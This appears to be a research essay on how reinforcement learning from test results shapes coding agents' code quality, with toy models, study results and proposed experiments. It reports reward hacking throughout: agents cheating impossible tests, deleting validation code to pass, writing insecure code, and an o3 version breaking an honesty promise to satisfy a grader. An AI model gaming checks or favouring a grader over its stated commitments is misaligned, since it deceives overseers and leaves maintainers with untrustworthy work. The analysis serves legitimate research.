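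Comparisons across studies don't clearly show whether models that game tests more also do worse by maintainers' standards. GPT-5 cheated often on ImpossibleBench, and the maintainers in METR's study found its code quality weak. In EvilGenie, however, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for gaming problems with sound tests, and GPT-5 did so less. Yet Sonnet 3.7 had the longer time horizon by the maintainers' standard in METR's study. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the studies used different tasks and harnesses.

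There are also good reasons to expect cheating on tests and poor engineering judgment to occur separately. An honest agent may write its own date parser when the project already has one, because it never learned that the project avoids duplicate code. Another agent may write clean, well-placed code on ordinary tasks and cheat only when the tests can't be passed honestly. In that case, fixing the tests would stop the cheating without improving the agent's choices on ordinary tasks.

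Gaming the tests can also distort measures of judgment. The lookup table in the C compiler task is mostly data and probably has few branches, so its structural erosion could be close to zero. By that metric, it might look better designed than the real compiler it replaced. A benchmark should check that a program does the task before scoring its structure.

Researchers could test for a link by running the same models on impossible tasks and on choices such as those in DepDec-Bench. ImpossibleBench tested only eight models. With that number, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and differences in general ability could still explain it. A stronger design would keep the model fixed and vary the prompt. If instructions that stop an agent from gaming tests also made it reuse dateutil more often, the two problems would probably share a cause.

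## What training on test results does to code quality

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. For a coding agent, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, each time in a fresh copy of the repository.
2. A program runs the hidden tests on every patch.
3. A patch that passes all the tests earns a reward of 1, and any other patch earns 0.
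4. The training algorithm makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* explains how to run such a loop on 512 GPUs. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for software agents.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a task from each patch's reward and uses the result to make patches like it more or less likely. If three of eight patches pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing patch gets +0.625 and each failing one gets −0.375, before any rescaling. In the date example, the patch that reuses dateutil and the hand-written parser would both get +0.625. If all eight patches pass, they all get zero, and the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

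### Three predictions

A reward that ignores quality can still change it. The direction depends on how quality relates to passing:

- **Quality drifts** if it has no effect on passing. Chance may move it either way, and nothing in the reward pushes it back.
- **Quality falls** if sloppy habits raise the pass rate. For example, an agent that copies a function and edits the copy can't break the code that uses the original.
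- **Quality rises** if clean code helps the agent pass. An agent that writes short functions may find its own bugs faster.

All three could happen in one training run, to different qualities.

In a toy model, an agent has two coding styles, clean and sloppy, with fixed pass rates of 60% and 66% respectively. Each training update multiplies a style's weight by exp(pass rate), so the odds of the agent using the sloppy style grow by a factor of exp(0.06) per update. After 50 updates, they have grown by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

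| Clean style passes | Sloppy style passes | Sloppy share at the start | Sloppy share after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 10% | 69% |
| 63% | 63% | 10% | 10% |
| 66% | 60% | 10% | Under 1% |

If the sloppy style took ten times as much work to maintain, the table would stay the same, because the formula doesn't include maintenance.

The number 50 is arbitrary, since real updates can be much larger or smaller. The form of the rule is less arbitrary, because several standard learning rules turn into this kind of growth as their steps become very small, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). A small advantage also has many chances to add up in real training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

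### Habits that the reward never mentions

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a more general rule, which turned out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait of an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the scoring rule stays fixed, then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

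A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it gain probability on average, for whatever reason. In the toy model's first update, the covariance is about 0.0055, and the sloppy share rises from 10% to 10.55%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the rule on a small language model that answered four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. Following hints had earned more reward than guessing, which succeeds only a quarter of the time. The equation closely tracked this change in the model's behavior.

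In another of their experiments, a trait could not spread if no answer showed it, even if it would have been useful. By the same logic, test-based training can't teach an agent to check the manifest if the agent never checks it in any attempt.

The equation also suggests a quick way to predict, before training, which direction code quality will move. One can score the quality of a model's attempts and check whether the better-built ones pass more often. The Needle in the Repo results allow a rough version of this check, and they show almost no relationship between structure and passing. That favors the first prediction, drift, but the results pool many models and projects, while training compares attempts by one model at one task.

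There is also little evidence for the third prediction. Cleaner code did not raise pass rates in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, and erosion in SlopCodeBench barely correlated with success at the next checkpoint. Clean code would also have to help the agent quickly to affect the reward, because an attempt at a single issue ends when the tests run, before the next programmer works on the code.

### The same model before and after training

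Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with several rewards, including one based only on the share of tests passed, then checked code quality with automatic analyzers on three sets of short programming problems. The arrows show the change from the untrained model to the one trained with the tests-only reward.

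| Model size | Free of SQL injection | Free of other security flaws | Passes a Python type checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 54.1% → 4.7% | 36.0% → 14.0% | 21.8% → 17.3% |
| 3 billion | 45.9% → 8.2% | 33.5% → 28.0% | 14.1% → 14.6% |
| 7 billion | 88.2% → 5.9% | 39.0% → 34.8% | 15.8% → 15.0% |

SQL injection is possible when a program pastes a user's input directly into a database command, because an attacker can then enter a command as input. Tests with ordinary inputs pass whether or not the program is vulnerable. On these problems, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that were functionally correct rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, while the number that were secure fell from 75 of 85 to 5 of 85. The odds of secure code fell 120-fold, a drop that would take about 80 updates in the toy model with a 6-point difference in pass rates.

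Yao and colleagues don't establish why the models came to favor the unsafe style. Pasting the input into the query may be an easier way to get it working. Luck is a less likely explanation because the share of secure programs fell sharply at all three model sizes, though all three models trained on the same problems. The analyzer errs on the side of false alarms over missed flaws, so some of the flagged programs may be safe.

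The type checker's results are different. It mostly looks for missing or inconsistent declarations of the kind of data a function handles, and a program can pass its tests without these declarations. For the two larger models, the type checker's results changed by only three or four programs out of 519. This result fits the first prediction, while the database problems fit the second.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), a Qwen3-32B agent at first found and read files before editing them, as a general developer would. After training, 71% of its actions were builds and checks, and another 14% were dependency upgrades. About 80% of its training tasks had involved dependencies, so it may have learned what those tasks had in common. With longer training, it reached a 65% success rate by deleting validation code.

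*RLPF* (2026) compared two rewards for the same model. With a reward for correctness alone, 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% when the reward included speed. Training on correctness alone therefore missed possible speed gains, but the comparison doesn't show whether that training made the programs slower.

This evidence leaves out most of what maintainers complain about. The models that Yao and colleagues trained wrote single short programs, with no existing code to reuse and no conventions to follow. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve code written by language models and found that only 70 measured any quality besides the one they targeted. Kadam also notes that GRPO has a known bias toward longer answers, especially wrong ones, but that researchers have not directly measured whether longer reasoning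 produces longer code. There seem to be no good measurements of structure, verbosity or mergeability in full coding agents before and after training on test results.

### The missing experiment

To measure how training on test results affects code quality, an experiment could train several copies of one model on the same tasks with the same computing budget. Some copies would earn reward only for passing tests, and others for passing tests and meeting quality criteria. At regular points in training, each copy would attempt the same unseen tasks. Maintainers would review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them, and researchers would also measure erosion, duplication and added dependencies.

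A trained agent solves harder tasks, which often need longer and more tangled fixes, so its average passing patch could look worse even if its coding habits had improved. The researchers should therefore compare patches on tasks that the agent passes both before and after training. They would also need several training runs for each reward, because drift could make code cleaner in one run and messier in another.

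An untrained copy would be a useful but insufficient baseline, because if both trained groups wrote better code than it did, the improvement might come from general programming skill. The difference between the two trained groups would show what the tests-only reward had left out.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training on tests might also teach an agent to work out what the grader checks and supply that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

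One experiment changes what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. Neither style is better in general, so ordinary judgment shouldn't favor either. If the two copies then write different code, the beliefs must have caused the difference, and the direction of the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

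Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the agent sided more with the grader. In the clearest example, the agent had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. When the documents set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other, the results changed little during training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty |
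|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late version broke the promise before it had seen any of the documents.

This is indirect evidence about code quality, because Højmark and colleagues did not test whether later versions wrote worse code. But an agent that tries to satisfy the grader has a reason to reuse dateutil only if it expects the grader to check for that. It might write clean code on a benchmark with quality criteria and careless code for a user who only runs the tests. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking case, the model added unrelated text-parsing code because a hidden grading file checked for it, and a maintainer would not have known what the code was for.

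The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This doesn't contradict the result for o3, because Olmo may have had too little training of this kind, or a different kind of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, formally explains why such traits spread. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, and guessing what the grader will reward is such a strategy. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests the same.

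In the two-style model, a habit that helps on every kind of task grows much more than one that helps on only one kind. Suppose 50 updates cover ten kinds of task equally. A habit that raises the pass rate by 6 points on every kind grows 20-fold, while a trick that does so on only one kind gets five useful updates and grows by a factor of 1.35. The same arithmetic applies to good habits, as long as they help the agent pass. For example, looking for an existing function could help in any repository, while knowing where one project keeps its date code helps only in that project.

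### SWE-2 and its reward

Cognition's SWE-2 is the best public example of further training that coincided with higher mergeability scores. It scored about 6 points higher than Kimi K3, the model it was trained from, on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. These gains suggest that training on success doesn't always ruin engineering judgment.

Cognition gives the reward as

R = S − λC,

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of reasoning effort. The formula has no separate term for quality, but it also doesn't settle what an attempt has to do to succeed. S could require only passing tests, or it could include written criteria like those in FrontierCode. Cognition also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its graders and fix them, and added instructions for the agent to follow to some tasks.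 Either change could have taught the model more than passing tests.

Unlike a plain test reward, the cost term can distinguish between patches that all pass. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar. An agent that spends $1.20 reading the project and then reusing dateutil earns 0.88. If it writes a parser straight away for $0.90, it earns 0.91. But if the parser takes $1.50 to write and debug, the agent earns 0.85, less than it would for reusing dateutil. The penalty favors the patch that costs the agent less to produce, which may not be the one that is easier to maintain.

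Training on test results seems to have reduced overthinking and excessive self-checking in Cognition's coding models. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-bench Pro but overthought problems and checked its own work too often. The next model, SWE-1.7, took 127 steps per run on FrontierCode 1.1, while SWE-2 took 53 at medium effort and scored higher. Cognition attributes this partly to stronger engineering judgment, but SWE-2 also has a different and much larger base model.

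The FrontierCode gains are limited evidence of better code quality. Cognition owns both the benchmark and the model. Kimi K3 had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding, so the comparison is between more training and less. SWE-2 also gained 4.5 points on DeepSWE and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4, where passing tests decides the score. A patch has to work before it can score anything on FrontierCode, so a model that merely solved more tasks would rise there too. Quality scores for only the patches that passed would help separate better code from more solved tasks.

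Comparisons between different models also can't isolate the effect of training on tests. In Kadam's tests of 13 current models, more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not faster code. This weakens any claim that code quality must fall as capability rises. But the models also differ in size, data and other kinds of training, any of which could have improved their code enough to hide a harmful effect of training on tests.

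### Rewarding quality directly

Developers can also put quality into the reward. Yao and colleagues tried this on the same models, with an analyzer that gave 1 point to a program without detected flaws and 0 to any other. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Reward | Database problems: correct | Secure | Both | General problems: correct | Passes type checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
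| None (untrained) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Analyzer only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and analyzer | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Adding the analyzer barely reduced correctness here. But in early experiments with the analyzer alone, the model learned to submit empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws.

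Averaging the two scores doesn't fully remove that incentive. With equal weights, an empty program earns 0.5 for having no flaws, as much as a correct program with a security hole. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a stricter rule that gives a bonus for efficient algorithms only when a program passes every test, so an empty program gets no bonus. Under this rule, the model learns nothing about efficiency from tasks it can't yet solve, so its developers trained it for correctness first.

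Even a genuine gain may be narrower than it looks if the same analyzer supplies both the reward and the final score. Kadam compared several techniques with the simple alternative of generating several programs and keeping the one the analyzers rate best. Fine-tuning beat this alternative only on the analyzers' own issue counts. It did not produce less complex code or do better on independent measures of quality. Structural metrics can be gamed in the same way as security checks. In one study that Kadam cites, effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability index and had no code smells.

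Written criteria can cover choices that analyzers miss. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for each issue, listing which files should matter, what kind of edit to expect and how many steps are reasonable. The agent earns reward for following the rubric as it works. This comes close to rewarding well-scoped edits, but a rubric that names the expected files could penalize a better fix in other files.

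A language model can also review each patch and grade it as a whole, although a persuasive answer may then score higher than a good one. Outside coding, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behavior. When a judge scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Comparing two patches for the same issue might also help.

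An AI judge that never runs the code can miss even invalid syntax. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a base model with one version trained on tests and another trained on an AI judge's scores. In a rerun, both trained versions wrote many programs with invalid syntax, yet their scores from AI judges stayed high. The researchers couldn't find the cause because records were missing, so this may not be gaming, but a judge that overlooks such errors would also reward code that contains them.

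Rewarding an agent for the tests it writes addresses one of the faults that METR's reviewers found most often. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), this kind of training raised success on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues by 7.8 points for a model that had first learned from examples. The model's typical test went from no checks to 11. An agent could inflate that number with trivial checks, but the model's tests also became better at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones.

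Other developers penalize bad methods. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that searches each attempt for known shortcuts and lowers the reward for the steps involved. Its developers found that removing leaked answers beforehand was not enough, because agents discover new shortcuts as they improve. A monitor that searches for known shortcuts will also miss some of the new ones at first.

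Rewarding an agent when the next change to its code succeeds would come closest to rewarding maintainability itself, but none of these methods does this. After each passing patch, a second agent could attempt a follow-up task, and the first agent would receive a higher reward if that attempt succeeded. Splitting a long function arbitrarily would not raise the reward unless it made the follow-up task easier.

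The signal would be weak, however. In CodeThread, starting from human-written rather than agent-written code raised later success by only about 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small between two individual patches would take about 800 follow-up attempts on each. Training can average over thousands of tasks instead, but grading each attempt would require at least one more agent run. The reward would also do little to discourage code that hinders people but not agents.
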